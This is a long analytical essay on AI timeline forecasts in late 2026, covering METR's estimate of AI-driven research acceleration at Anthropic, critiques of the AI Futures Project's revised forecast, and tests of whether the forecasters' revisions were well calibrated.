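| Davidson's toy model | AI improving its own software | Some time in 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, filtered | Simulations that match a 1.7x pace in November 2026 | February 2027 |

### Extrapolating research taste

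Research taste separates a SAR from an AI that can only write code. The simplest method is to assume that AI's taste improves steadily as its general capability grows, and estimate when it will match the best human researcher's. This is a simplified version of the second stage of the AI Futures Model.

On a scale of taste measured in standard deviations, the median researcher is at 0 and the best of a thousand is at about 3.1. Suppose, as an invented example, that AI was at −0.5 in September 2026 and gains 2 standard deviations a year at the historical pace of progress. It would then need to gain another 3.6 to match the best of a thousand researchers.

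| Pace of progress | Gain in taste per year | Time to reach 3.1 | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical rate | 2.0 | 22 months | July 2028 |
| 1.3x | 2.6 | 17 months | February 2028 |
| 2x | 4.0 | 11 months | August 2027 |
| 3x | 6.0 | 7 months | April 2027 |

The 2x row is close to the authors' real results, which were July or September 2027 depending on whether they accounted for uncertainty in the parameters. The 1.3x and 3x rows are the ends of the range METR would not have found surprising, and their dates are ten months apart.

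This method has an advantage over the rest of the argument because it doesn't depend on what caused the acceleration. It assumes only that the recent pace will continue, not that automation will increase it, so someone who rejects METR's 80% guess could still accept the result. But if Cotra is right, even a constant pace requires AI to contribute more as research gets harder.

The weak point is the starting level of AI's taste, which is hard for forecasters to measure. AECI tracks well-specified tasks, but taste matters most when nobody has specified the task. In the example, putting AI one standard deviation lower in September 2026 delays the 2x date by a modest three months, to November 2027. If AI's taste improves more slowly than its benchmark scores, as Greenblatt had found when he tested models in April, a faster rise in AECI may not bring a SAR forward by the same proportion.

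### Filtering the simulations

The authors also ran the full AI Futures Model many times, with the same equations and parameter ranges as before. They discarded every run that didn't match METR's estimate for November 2026, then looked at when a SAR arrived in the remaining runs. The table shows the procedure with invented numbers.

| Run | AI-driven pace, May 2026 | AI-driven pace, November 2026 | SAR |
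|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0x | 1.1x | 2036 |
| B | 1.1x | 1.1x | 2032 |
| C | 1.1x | 1.2x | 2030 |
| D | 1.2x | 1.3x | Late 2028 |
| E | 1.2x | 1.7x | July 2027 |
| F | 1.1x | 1.7x | February 2027 |
| G | 1.0x | 1.7x | January 2027 |

The median of all seven runs is late 2028. Only runs E, F and G match a pace of 1.7x in November, and their median is February 2027. Of those three, only E also matches a pace of 1.2x in May, and its date is later than that median.

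The real simulations followed the same pattern. With the November condition alone, the median for SAR was February 2027. Adding the condition that AI was speeding up progress by 1.2x in May moved the forecast later. Most runs that reached 1.7x in November had grown faster than a rise from 1.2x in May, and faster growth led to an earlier SAR.

February 2027 is several months earlier than the date from the simple taste extrapolation because the full model includes the further speedup from automation and usually starts with better AI taste. In the median surviving run, AI already matched the taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. Nobody measured that level of taste. It is inferred from the fast pace, because good taste is one of the few things in the model that can produce such a pace.

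Filtering is a sound way to combine a model with new data if the model is roughly right and the data are accurate, but both conditions are doubtful here. Fewer than one in 25 of Kokotajlo's simulations reached a pace of 1.7x, so the forecast comes from a small, unusual group of runs in which several parameters probably took extreme values together. If the model missed something, these runs may have the right pace for the wrong reason, which would make them a poor guide to later progress.

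The procedure also takes the 1.7x as given. A forecaster who had given it a 4% chance should consider that METR might have measured wrongly. To bring that forecaster to even odds, METR's result would have to be 24 times as likely if the acceleration were that large as if it were not. Strong evidence can do that, and METR had seen a lot that it could not publish. The authors also knew the model might be faulty, so they could reasonably give its 4% less weight. Still, some chance of a lower pace should remain, and every run with a lower pace implies a later SAR.

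### The other simple methods

The labour method extrapolates from Anthropic employees' reports of how much faster AI makes them, assuming exponential growth. It gives the latest date, mid-2028. Lifland and colleagues thought an exponential curve might be too conservative, and the method leaves out the extra speed from automation. But they also said the reports might be too optimistic, which could offset both.

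Another method extends the trends in an Anthropic graph of how the share of the company's research tasks at each level of automation has changed. This puts a SAR in late 2027, again without counting any speedup from automation. The writer Benjamin Todd got a similar answer with much the same method. Mowshowitz quotes his conclusion that Claude would lead Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027, and that nearly full automation was plausible by the end of the year.

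The method based on ECI starts from the inference that each additional ECI point must recently have raised research uplift by a larger factor than before, because otherwise AI could not be speeding up research as much as METR believed. For example, a gain of 15 points would raise uplift by about a third if each point added 2%, double it at 5%, and more than triple it at 8%. The authors extended the recent increase in this factor in a straight line. If staff reports of past uplift are accurate, the result is December 2027. If AI provided no meaningful help a year ago, all of the growth happened within twelve months, so the line is steeper and the date is July 2027.

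The last of the simple models, from Tom Davidson, a researcher who writes for Forethought, predicts superintelligence in about a year, and a SAR must come before that. But the prediction holds only if there is a software-only singularity, in which AI keeps improving its own software at an accelerating rate even when computing power stays the same. That is a substantial assumption, since successive doublings got faster in only 38% of the December 2025 simulations. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Davidson treated METR's findings as strong evidence that AI would soon automate AI research, but as only moderate evidence that an explosion would follow.

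The dates agree fairly well, and most are in the second half of 2027. As in August, though, the agreement is only modest evidence that they are right, because the benchmark scores, staff reports and automation graph all come from Anthropic, and several of the methods start from the same METR estimate. If that estimate is too high, most of these dates are too early.

### The new forecasts

Every forecaster on the team gave a SAR a better than even chance of arriving in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. In August, Kokotajlo had been the most bullish of them, and he had given a SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. His median therefore moved about a year or more earlier in twelve weeks. No single revision in 2025 had moved it later by as much, except possibly the one in August 2025.

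The authors' estimates of the chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) would arrive before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%. Even the lowest estimate was well above the 23% Kokotajlo had given in August, when Lifland's median for TED-AI was around the start of 2033. The authors still disagreed, with medians on both sides of the start of 2028.

These forecasts are somewhat more cautious than the filtered model's. In the scenario, general superintelligence arrives only four months after a SAR. If the team had fully accepted that speed and a median of February 2027 for SAR, it would probably have given TED-AI by the end of that year a higher chance than 35% to 65%. The lower figures allow for a slower takeoff, errors in the model, or both.

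Some sympathetic readers agreed with the new forecast only in part. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thought it had moved in the right direction but put the chance of a SAR in 2027 at a little under 50%. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objected in particular to the step from SAR to TED-AI.

In the update, Lifland and colleagues also wrote that if a SAR was coming in 2027, it was extremely urgent to pause frontier AI development or substantially slow it down, ideally across the whole industry and then by international agreement. They thought companies were not on track to align a SAR, and that China could probably steal the method for training one. This urgency explains why they published before they had finished working out what had gone wrong with their model.

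### Why the model was wrong

The authors looked for changes to the model's parameters and structure that could have produced the observed pace. They called the analysis highly preliminary and drew no strong conclusions. One of their leading candidates concerned coding by AI close to the AC level.

In the model, AI can speed up software progress by doing more of the coding or by choosing better experiments (research taste). Kokotajlo's August estimate of coding uplift was only 2x. If the true figure was much higher, the model would have understated the pace of progress even with the right estimate of research taste. Alternatively, AI's research taste may have been better than the authors thought. Davidson didn't rule out either explanation, or some other cause.

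The two explanations lead to different dates. In most of the filtered simulations, the 1.7x comes from better taste, which would mean that AI is already some way towards a SAR. More coding labour has diminishing returns, and an AI superb at coding may still be a poor judge of what to try. If coding explains most of the surprise, the filtered model's starting value for AI's taste is too high and its February 2027 date is too early.

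Mowshowitz offered the less technical explanation that forecasters had given too little weight to what the companies were already saying. In late September, Anthropic had estimated a speedup of at least 1.5x in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5. That estimate came after the August forecast, so it can't explain the error by itself. But the authors already had Anthropic's two staff surveys in August, and they made two adjustments to the reported growth in uplift, the correction for Mythos and Kokotajlo's longer doubling time. Both made the forecast later. Each was reasonable on its own, but METR's estimate suggests that together they moved the forecast too far.

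## Objections to the November 2026 forecast

Karthik Tadepalli, who writes the blog Beyond Imitation, at first agreed with the forecast's main evidence and published an explainer that largely confirmed METR's findings about Anthropic. On 22 November he wrote that he had grown less and less comfortable with that position and did not expect superintelligence in 2027.

Tadepalli criticised the AI Futures Project's forecast of a 35% to 65% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) before 2028. He overstated the forecast by summarising it as a prediction of superintelligence in 2027, because TED-AI is a lower milestone and the range extends well below 50%, but the update's own title announced an intelligence explosion in 2027. He mainly argued that AI had probably caused less of Anthropic's acceleration than METR guessed, and that AI able to automate AI research might not soon be able to do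 everyone else's work.

### Experimental compute as another cause

Tadepalli points out that METR dismissed faster growth in training compute as the explanation but did not rule out faster growth in experimental compute. He and Cotra had assumed that experimental compute was growing at its usual rate when they worked out how much AI must be helping. Using one of Greenblatt's models, he calculated that twice the usual amount of experimental compute would make overall progress 1.24x as fast with no extra help from AI.

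A simplified formula gives the same answer. It assumes that labour matters slightly more than compute, and that software accounts for two thirds of overall progress:

software progress = (labour uplift)^0.55 × (experimental compute)^0.45

overall progress = 1/3 + 2/3 × software progress

Doubling compute makes software progress about 1.37x (2^0.45) as fast and overall progress 1.24x as fast. The table uses the formula to find how much AI must speed up researchers' work to produce METR's main estimate of 1.9x, or the 1.4x METR found when it included models from all developers.

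| Anthropic's experimental compute | Labour uplift needed for 1.4x overall | Labour uplift needed for 1.9x overall |
|---|---|---|
| On trend | 2.4x | 4.7x |
| Twice the trend | 1.3x | 2.7x |
| Four times the trend | None | 1.5x |

The formula also leaves out that research gets harder as it advances, so the real requirements would be higher. Doubling the compute greatly reduces how much AI must help, but at METR's main estimate AI would still have to make researchers more than 2.5x as fast. Tadepalli expected experimental compute to be roughly as important as AI uplift. At 1.9x overall, that would take about 2.6 times the usual amount of experimental compute.

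He had no figures for how much computing power Anthropic was using for experiments. He reasoned that a company whose researchers become more productive should give them more chips, and that it would be crazy for Anthropic not to. Anthropic did have that incentive, but it also needed chips to serve a fast-growing number of paying customers. METR saw internal data and still guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. METR redacted its reasons, so outsiders can't tell how carefully it had considered the role of experiments.

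If AI caused only half of the extra speed, the AI-driven pace would be about 1.45x instead of 1.7x. The filtered simulations would then give a later date for a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). The extrapolation of research taste would still hold if Anthropic kept its extra chips.

### What a sevenfold speedup would mean

Cotra's argument implied that AI must be making Anthropic's researchers several times as fast, but the direct evidence was weak. METR described informal Slack polls in which staff used emoji reactions to report how much the latest model sped up their work, and the reported speedup reached 12x in October. In his explainer, Tadepalli had used a lower figure of 7x, which was enough to produce an AI-driven pace of about 1.6x in Greenblatt's model. Tadepalli now asked how many people and chips a 7x speedup would be equivalent to.

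His answers are consistent with two exchange rates. The first treats a team four times as large as only twice as fast, because people get in one another's way, so a speedup of *s* is worth *s*² times as many people. The second follows from the exponents in the formula above, which make the same speedup worth *s*^1.22 times as much experimental compute. For a 7x speedup:

people: 7² = 49, so losing 1 − 1/49, or 98%, would cancel the gain

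compute: 7^1.22 ≈ 10.7, so losing 1 − 1/10.7, or 91%, would cancel the gain

Anthropic would therefore rather lose 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its experimental compute, than lose its best models. Tadepalli suspected that the company's researchers would reject both statements.

OpenAI had put a similar question to its own staff, in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November. By Tadepalli's account, the median researcher would give up 30% of the team's compute or 40% of its headcount to use frontier AI instead of GPT-5.2, a model from late 2025. The same exchange rates turn these answers into speedups:

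people: √(1 ÷ 0.6) ≈ 1.29

compute: (1 ÷ 0.7)^(1/1.22) ≈ 1.34

An uplift of about 1.3x would make overall progress only 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast, before accounting for research getting harder. Tadepalli thought the true uplift was higher than 1.3x, but not by much.

The two figures have different baselines. The 7x is how much faster researchers are with AI than without it, while the 1.3x is how much faster they are with the newest AI than with GPT-5.2. If GPT-5.2 already made them 1.5x as fast, the total would be about 2x. For the total to reach 7x, GPT-5.2 would need to have made them more than 5x as fast, but METR's trial of late-2025 tools measured speedups of only 1.04x and 1.22x. Even if that trial missed much of the benefit, the different baselines explain only a small part of the gap. The later baseline may also be reasonable, because METR was measuring how much progress had sped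 up since October 2025.

The 98% figure relies more heavily on the square-root rule than the 1.3x figure does. The rule may be a fair guide to the effect of losing 40% of a team, but it's much less certain that a fiftieth of the staff could cover all of a company's research, however good their tools. Even without the rule, 7x isn't much easier to believe. If people never got in one another's way, a 7x speedup would still match the contribution of 86% of the researchers, and the OpenAI answer on headcount would imply a speedup of 1.7x.

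A company that would give up 98% of its researchers to keep its AI would also be close to passing a research version of the Automated Coder test. The authors thought a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) was still some way off, so it is more likely that the staff reports were too high or described something narrower than research output.

Tadepalli wrote his review of METR's assessment in eight hours and thought it would have taken a full working week without AI, a speedup of 5x. He might have reported 5x in a survey, although it applied only to one burst of work. He also suspected that asking for multiples invites high answers, since people who say they are 12x as productive might hesitate to say they are 1,100% more productive.

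Lifland and colleagues mostly used methods that don't rely on self-reports, but the objection still affects their case. If a 1.7x AI-driven pace requires an uplift of at least 4x, and researchers' trade-offs suggest an uplift nearer 2x, then either the pace estimate is too high or factors other than AI caused more of the pace than assumed. However, the trade-offs come from OpenAI and the pace from Anthropic, which weakens the objection.

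### Evidence from OpenAI and Google

The pseudonymous commenter Grendel1209 (2026) argued in *Grendel1209's Shortform* that the difference between the companies shouldn't matter much, because OpenAI's models were not far behind Anthropic's. If AI had nearly doubled Anthropic's pace, it should have had a large effect at OpenAI too. OpenAI's researchers were using about ten times as many tokens (the units of text that models process) as in July, and changing about eight times as many lines of code per person, but the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off.

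That is what one would expect if chips limited the number of experiments. Researchers could still be choosing better experiments, which a count would miss. The figures cast more doubt on estimates based on the volume of code. Kwa inferred from a similar eightfold rise at Anthropic, which the company had reported, that its researchers were 2.5x as productive. At OpenAI, a rise of that size came with a much smaller stated willingness to give up colleagues or chips.

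OpenAI's agents also performed unevenly in its own measurements. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference (running trained models). OpenAI said people were still central to AI development.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) used data from OpenAI and Google to criticize the forecasts more broadly. He compared AI's 80% time horizons on real work inside the companies with estimates based on benchmark scores. For the same models, the benchmark-based estimates were 33 times too long at OpenAI and 41 times too long at Google. The horizons in *AI 2027* were more than 110 times too long at both. For the best models of 1 September, the benchmark-based estimate was 26.7 hours, but by his ratios the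 figure for real work was about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google.

An agent that finishes almost half of its two-to-four-hour tasks but reaches 80% reliability only at 12 minutes is failing many short tasks, some of which may be impossible as written. If 15% of tasks were impossible, an agent would have to complete 94% of the rest to score 80%. Naam considered this objection and the possibility that Anthropic was far ahead. Even a much smaller gap than Naam's would be a serious problem for a forecast based on time horizons. The November forecast is less affected because it relied mainly on METR's work at Anthropic.

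Naam also called Anthropic's redactions irresponsible and wanted the company to publish the kind of data that OpenAI had released. His complaint is hard to dismiss because such an alarming forecast draws on the redacted evidence.

Other OpenAI data strengthened the case for acceleration. On 22 November, the same day as Tadepalli's article, the company published its record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). The loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) calculated that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025.

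Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown. If every tenfold increase in training compute cut the loss by 10%, the loss would fall from 1.00 to 0.90, then 0.81, then 0.73, a smaller drop each time. The sevenfold acceleration is therefore striking. It also comes from a second company and doesn't depend on Anthropic's index or on anyone's impression of their own productivity.

The calculation doesn't show that AI was becoming more capable seven times as fast, since a given drop in loss doesn't correspond to a fixed gain in useful ability. It also doesn't identify the cause. OpenAI wrote that AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of pretraining advances as soon as 2027, which suggests that the company didn't think this had happened yet. If its researchers' answers are roughly right, the loss of its models fell much faster while AI gave the researchers only moderate extra help. That would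 fit Tadepalli's view that other causes mattered, though it makes the acceleration itself harder to doubt.

Tadepalli's argument about Google DeepMind concerns how much a company gains from using its own AI. The analysis firm SemiAnalysis had argued that DeepMind was no longer a frontier lab, citing departures from its reinforcement learning teams and poor use of computing power. Tadepalli had agreed, because he expected OpenAI and Anthropic to stay ahead by using better internal models. But DeepMind's new Gemini models then did very well on benchmarks, and DeepMind's published results on research automation looked more like OpenAI's than like METR's account of Anthropic.

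A company that progresses at 1.9 times the old rate for six months gains more than five months on a rival still moving at the old rate. DeepMind seemed to catch up instead, which is some evidence against a large and lasting advantage from internal AI. Google's enormous computing power and the spread of good ideas between companies could also explain this. To describe the gap six months earlier, Tadepalli also compared Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, one of its smaller, cheaper models, with its rivals' strongest models. He conceded that DeepMind was probably still behind on internal models. His point is stronger evidence against one company pulling away than against the forecast that some company will have a SAR in 2027.

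### From AI research to all expert work

Even if AI caused all of Anthropic's acceleration, TED-AI might not follow soon after a SAR. The AI Futures Model assumes that more AI research will lead from one to the other. Tadepalli replied that people who forecast later dates usually reject this assumption. They expect progress to depend on things outside AI research, such as collecting data on other kinds of work, and METR had studied only the automation of AI research. He found such a bottleneck plausible but said he hadn't thought about it enough to take a side.

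This seems to be his strongest argument, although it doesn't affect the SAR forecast. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, similarly separates the claim that AI will soon automate most of the work of building better AI from the claim that this will quickly produce AI far more capable than any person. Someone can accept the first and doubt the second. The authors themselves were less confident of TED-AI in 2027 than of a SAR.

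Two days after Tadepalli's article, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel defended the disputed step in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026). He argued that better learning methods tend to work everywhere. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind current language models, to improve translation, and it turned out to be good at generating text and images. They first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple coding problems. Patel also thought AI could measure its own general progress, for example by how well it predicts unseen text or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game.

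One critic, Cindy Wu, objected that turning vague goals into measures that AI can't game is most of the work of building AGI and requires a great deal of data. Patel responded with a study he had funded, which examined public training datasets from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the improvement in pretraining than better model designs did. The gains in data came mainly from better filtering and from synthetic text, which machine-learning researchers can produce without expertise in other fields.

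The study is useful evidence about pretraining but less informative about skills that people rarely write down, such as running a project or knowing what a client will accept, where more filtering may not help. Patel said that GPT-6 could solve famous open problems in mathematics but couldn't be his video editor. He imagined AI research compressing the progress between GPT-3 and GPT-6 into one year, and expected generally capable AI within a year of a system such as GPT-7 or GPT-8. If a SAR arrived during 2027, a one-year gap would put TED-AI in 2028, so his argument supports the authors' mechanism better than their date.

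Epoch AI had tested six recent models on tasks from its own work, which includes research and data analysis. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (17 November 2026), it reported that none of them met the standard it expects of its employees on any task. Staff graded the work by hand. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two models roughly tied on the Epoch Capabilities Index. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

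Those are failures of the judgement that a SAR would need. The 17-point gap between two models with nearly equal index scores is also a problem for the November forecast, which relies on Anthropic's version of that index. But these results come from one organisation at one time, so they don't show how fast models are improving. A forecast for late 2027 can be right even if every model falls short in November 2026. Two Claude models had already reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

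### Who changed their minds, and how far

Tadepalli also found it suspicious that people updated more readily towards short timelines than towards long ones. After METR's assessment, some posted that they felt physically ill. OpenAI's report came out less than two weeks later and gave reasons for a smaller change. A lopsided reaction is a good reason to check one's reasoning, but it doesn't show which evidence is better. People may reasonably react more strongly to a small chance of something terrible than to news that it might take longer.

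Mowshowitz thought many people had updated months too late, since AI companies' own statements should have persuaded them. This is a little unfair, because those companies benefit when investors believe their products are improving quickly, and outside researchers with internal access are a better source. He also worried that some people were now overreacting by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the default. His complaint and Tadepalli's are compatible, since people who ignore evidence for months may overreact when they respond to it.

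He put the chance of a SAR in 2027 at somewhat less than even, a less confident forecast than the authors'. He said he would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to a SAR existed by the end of 2028, even without any attempt to slow down. He thought that any plan should work whether the crucial events came in 2027 or later.

Others moved further. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave three days of talks and an interview to Patel. According to Mowshowitz, Christiano believed that very rapid progress was coming very soon, that AI could take over within six to 12 months, and that companies should pause until alignment and security were in a much better state. The takeover claim is about what could happen, so it isn't directly comparable with a median date for a SAR.

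Patel now expected superintelligence by 2030, although he had spent the previous year and a half arguing that models were less useful than they looked because they lacked a basic human ability to learn. He still held that view of current models. Predicting superintelligence by 2030 is a much weaker claim than predicting it by 2027, so a reader could agree with Patel and still reject the AI Futures Project's dates.

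The press was more careful than in January. Croxton's (2026) article in *Defense One*, *‘I was seriously wrong’*, ran under the headline "Experts say superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as next year". The "may" fits the authors' forecast for TED-AI, but the headline again replaces that milestone with a higher one, superintelligence. Kahn's (2026) article in *Fortune*, *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key*, covered a proposal to coordinate a slowdown using a measure of how well models predict text. The proposal came while many people in the industry were alarmed by a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and a report on AI speeding up AI research.

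The authors came closest to replying on 27 November, when Kokotajlo debated Ege Erdil, a researcher who expects AI to take much longer to automate the economy. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, wrote that they mainly disagreed about the chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put it above 50% and Erdil at around 20%. Kokotajlo still expected superintelligence in 2027, so neither Tadepalli's article nor OpenAI's survey had visibly changed his mind.

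The two men agreed that their probabilities didn't differ hugely and that either was high enough to require a serious plan. Their central estimates of the date are much further apart, with Erdil's median for full automation at 2040. By the end of 2027, he expected AI that could beat any video game on Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

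## Were the revisions good calibration or moved goalposts?

Kokotajlo and Lifland pushed their AGI dates back during 2025, then moved them earlier during 2026. The table lists these dates under the TED-AI definition of AGI.

| Date | Forecaster | Milestone | Old median | New median | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Lifland | TED-AI | 2031 | 2033 | Corrected model, METR's developer trial |
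| August 2025 | Kokotajlo | TED-AI | 2028 | End of 2029 | Better models, slightly slow progress |
| November 2025 | Kokotajlo | TED-AI | End of 2029 | About 2030 | Events slower than the scenario |
| November 2025 | Lifland | TED-AI | 2033 | 2035 | Interim results from the new model |
| December 2025 | Kokotajlo | TED-AI | About 2030 | December 2030 | AI Futures Model |
| January 2026 | Lifland | AC | Mid-2032 | Early 2032 | AI Futures Model |
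| January 2026 | Lifland | TED-AI | 2035 | January 2035 | AI Futures Model |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | AC | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 | Faster progress in coding agents |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | TED-AI | December 2030 | About mid-2029 | Faster progress in coding agents |
| April 2026 | Lifland | AC | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 | Faster progress in coding agents |
| April 2026 | Lifland | TED-AI | January 2035 | About mid-2033 | Faster progress in coding agents |
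| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | AC | Mid-2028 | November 2027 | Coding uplift and revenue |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | TED-AI | About mid-2029 | By February 2029 | Coding uplift and revenue |
| August 2026 | Lifland | AC | Mid-2030 | January 2030 | Coding uplift and revenue |
| August 2026 | Lifland | TED-AI | About mid-2033 | About the start of 2033 | Coding uplift and revenue |
| November 2026 | Kokotajlo | SAR | About the end of 2028 | 2027 | METR's work at Anthropic |
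| November 2026 | Lifland | SAR | Later than Kokotajlo's | 2027 | METR's work at Anthropic |

For TED-AI, Lifland and colleagues gave a range in November 2026: a 35% to 65% chance of arrival before 2028, depending on the forecaster.

The authors revised their forecast in 2025 mostly because they were fixing their own model, and in 2026 mostly in response to events. The fixes are a reason to trust the new dates more than the old ones, but they didn't reflect new information about AI. When the forecast returned to 2027, the authors did not go back to the April 2025 model, which they still agreed had mistakes.

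### What it would take to show good calibration

Forecasters are well calibrated if events happen about as often as their probabilities imply, so roughly seven in ten of the events they rate at 70% should happen. Checking this takes many forecasts with known outcomes. With only ten forecasts at 70%, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would see five or fewer come true about 15% of the time.

Kokotajlo and Lifland were forecasting a handful of milestones, and none had arrived by November 2026. Revising a forecast six times still gives only one test, because every version will be checked against the same outcome. The milestones are also correlated. If AC arrives surprisingly early, SAR and TED-AI probably will too.

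Even the outcome will be weaker evidence than people may expect. Suppose one forecaster gives TED-AI a 60% chance of arriving before 2028 and another gives it 20%. Its arrival by then would favour the first forecaster by three to one, and its absence would favour the second by two to one. Neither result would be enough on its own to show who is the better forecaster.

*AI 2027* gave its graded predictions as single values without probabilities, so they can't show whether its authors were well calibrated. If a benchmark score falls short of a predicted 85%, we know the prediction was too high, but not whether the authors were too confident in it.

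Kokotajlo's August distribution gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by at least 1.7x in November, but METR's estimate implied that it was. This is the one number in the record that resembles a resolved forecast. Events that a calibrated forecaster gives less than a 4% chance should happen less than one time in 25, so the miss counts against the August forecast and suggests overconfidence. But the distribution was a model's output, not Kokotajlo's own final judgement, and METR's estimate could be wrong. People also notice a surprising miss and overlook the many unremarkable probabilities that the same model got right.

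### Probabilities shouldn't drift, but median dates may

We can test revisions before anyone knows the outcome. A forecaster who expects next month's evidence to raise a probability from 30% to 40% should already be at 40%. The evidence may still move the probability a long way, but the forecaster should expect the average change to be zero. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. *Divisible Updating*, a theoretical paper on belief revision, lists it among the properties of Bayesian updating, which means revising beliefs by the rules of probability.

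The rule applies to the probability of a fixed event, such as TED-AI arriving before 2028. In the invented distribution used near the start, the chance of arrival by the end of 2027 was 22%, including 6% for 2026. If 2026 ends without the milestone, the chance falls to 17%. If the milestone arrives in 2026, the chance becomes 100%. Weighting the two cases gives the original figure:

0.06 × 100% + 0.94 × 17% ≈ 22%

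A rational forecaster's probability can fall year after year while the milestone has yet to arrive. The declines balance out only across all cases, including those in which the milestone arrived.

The rule doesn't apply to median dates. Imagine a forecaster who gives a 60% chance that current methods are enough and AGI arrives in 2028, and a 40% chance that they aren't and it arrives in 2040. The median is 2028. If next year's results will settle the question, the median has a 60% chance of staying at 2028 and a 40% chance of moving to 2040. The average of those future medians is late 2032, almost five years later than today's median, even though the forecaster has made no mistake.

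AGI forecasts have long late tails, so both effects tend to push medians later. The repeated revisions to later dates made in 2025 are therefore not in themselves a sign of bias. The 2026 revisions to earlier dates are harder to explain this way, because the news had to be strong enough to outweigh that tendency.

### Movement and uncertainty

A forecaster can also change a probability too much or too little without any predictable drift. In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2021) developed a test for this that compares how far a belief moves with how much closer it gets to certainty.

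For a probability *p*, uncertainty is p(1 − p). It is greatest at 50%, where it equals 0.25, and falls to zero at 0% or 100%. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in *p*. For a rational forecaster, the two are equal on average:

expected movement = expected fall in uncertainty

Take a forecaster who starts at 20% and learns the answer in one step. Uncertainty falls from 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.16, to zero. There is a 20% chance that the probability rises by 0.8 and an 80% chance that it falls by 0.2:

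0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.128 + 0.032 = 0.16

Splitting the news into several steps doesn't change the expected total movement. Someone whose estimate keeps swinging between 20% and 60% is therefore probably overreacting, because the movement adds up while the uncertainty stays high. Becoming nearly certain after very little movement is also suspect.

Two forecasters have published enough figures to try the calculation. Lifland told AXRP in early 2026 that he thought Kokotajlo still put the chance of AGI by the end of 2027 at about 20%. Kokotajlo's later figures were 25% in April and 23% in August, and in November his figure was somewhere in the team's range of 35% to 65%. Greenblatt, in his posts for Redwood Research, gives three figures for the chance that AI fully automates AI research before 2029.

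| Forecast | Published chances | Movement | Uncertainty, start to end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, TED-AI before 2028 | 20%, 25%, 23%, then 35% to 65% | 0.02 to 0.18 | 0.16 to between 0.23 and 0.25 |
| Greenblatt, automated AI research before 2029 | 25%, 15%, then almost 30% | 0.03 | 0.19 to 0.21 |

Both forecasters changed their estimates and ended up less certain than they began, which on its own looks like too much movement. For Kokotajlo, the excess looks smaller when April 2025 is included. His median then was 2028, so he probably put the chance of AGI by the end of 2027 below 50%. If he put it at 40%, an assumed figure, his uncertainty was about the same in November 2026 as at publication, and his movement was 0.06 to 0.22.

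Neither result is good evidence of irrationality, because the equality holds only on average and single cases vary widely. In the worked example, the forecaster who learns that the event will happen has a movement of 0.64, four times the average. Any forecaster who starts at 20% on an event that turns out to happen also has to pass through probabilities near 50%, where uncertainty is highest, unless the answer comes all at once. The test needs many questions, and these two forecasters were reading the same evidence about closely related ones.

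The event Kokotajlo was forecasting also changed slightly. From August, his forecasts assumed that no one would deliberately slow AI down, which raises the probability even if he learned nothing new.

### Slow reaction or overreaction

Forecasters who adjust too little to new evidence make several revisions in a row in the same direction as they catch up, while those who overreact have to reverse earlier revisions. Kokotajlo's TED-AI median moved later three times and then earlier three times. These runs are only weak evidence that he adjusted too little, because six tosses of a fair coin switch between heads and tails at most once about 19% of the time.

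Lifland's longer record is more suggestive. Up to 2025, he was probably reacting too slowly. In the dated history from AI Futures Project, his median moved earlier five times in a row between 2021 and April 2025. Five changes in the same direction would happen by chance one time in 16, even ignoring the usual push towards later dates. In 2021 he had discounted short timelines because he thought they were what drew people to AI safety. A year later he wrote that he and other forecasters had badly underestimated progress on two benchmarks. He no longer remembers exactly why he moved to 2035 in mid-2024, but thinks it was partly because he spent time around people with earlier dates.

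The pattern isn't proof, because AI may have surprised everyone several times in a row. Kokotajlo had moved his AGI forecast to 2027 by the end of 2022 and kept it there for two years.

After publication, there are more direct signs that the forecasters updated too slowly. In December 2025 Kokotajlo wrote that he expected his next revision to be towards earlier dates, which violates the rule against predictable drift. In August 2026 he and his co-authors discounted the reported growth in uplift, and within three months they had to move their dates much earlier. Mowshowitz thought many people had reacted too late, while Tadepalli thought they had reacted to METR too quickly.

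Both complaints could be right, but about different evidence. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people reacted too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence in a controlled experiment, in betting markets and in financial markets.

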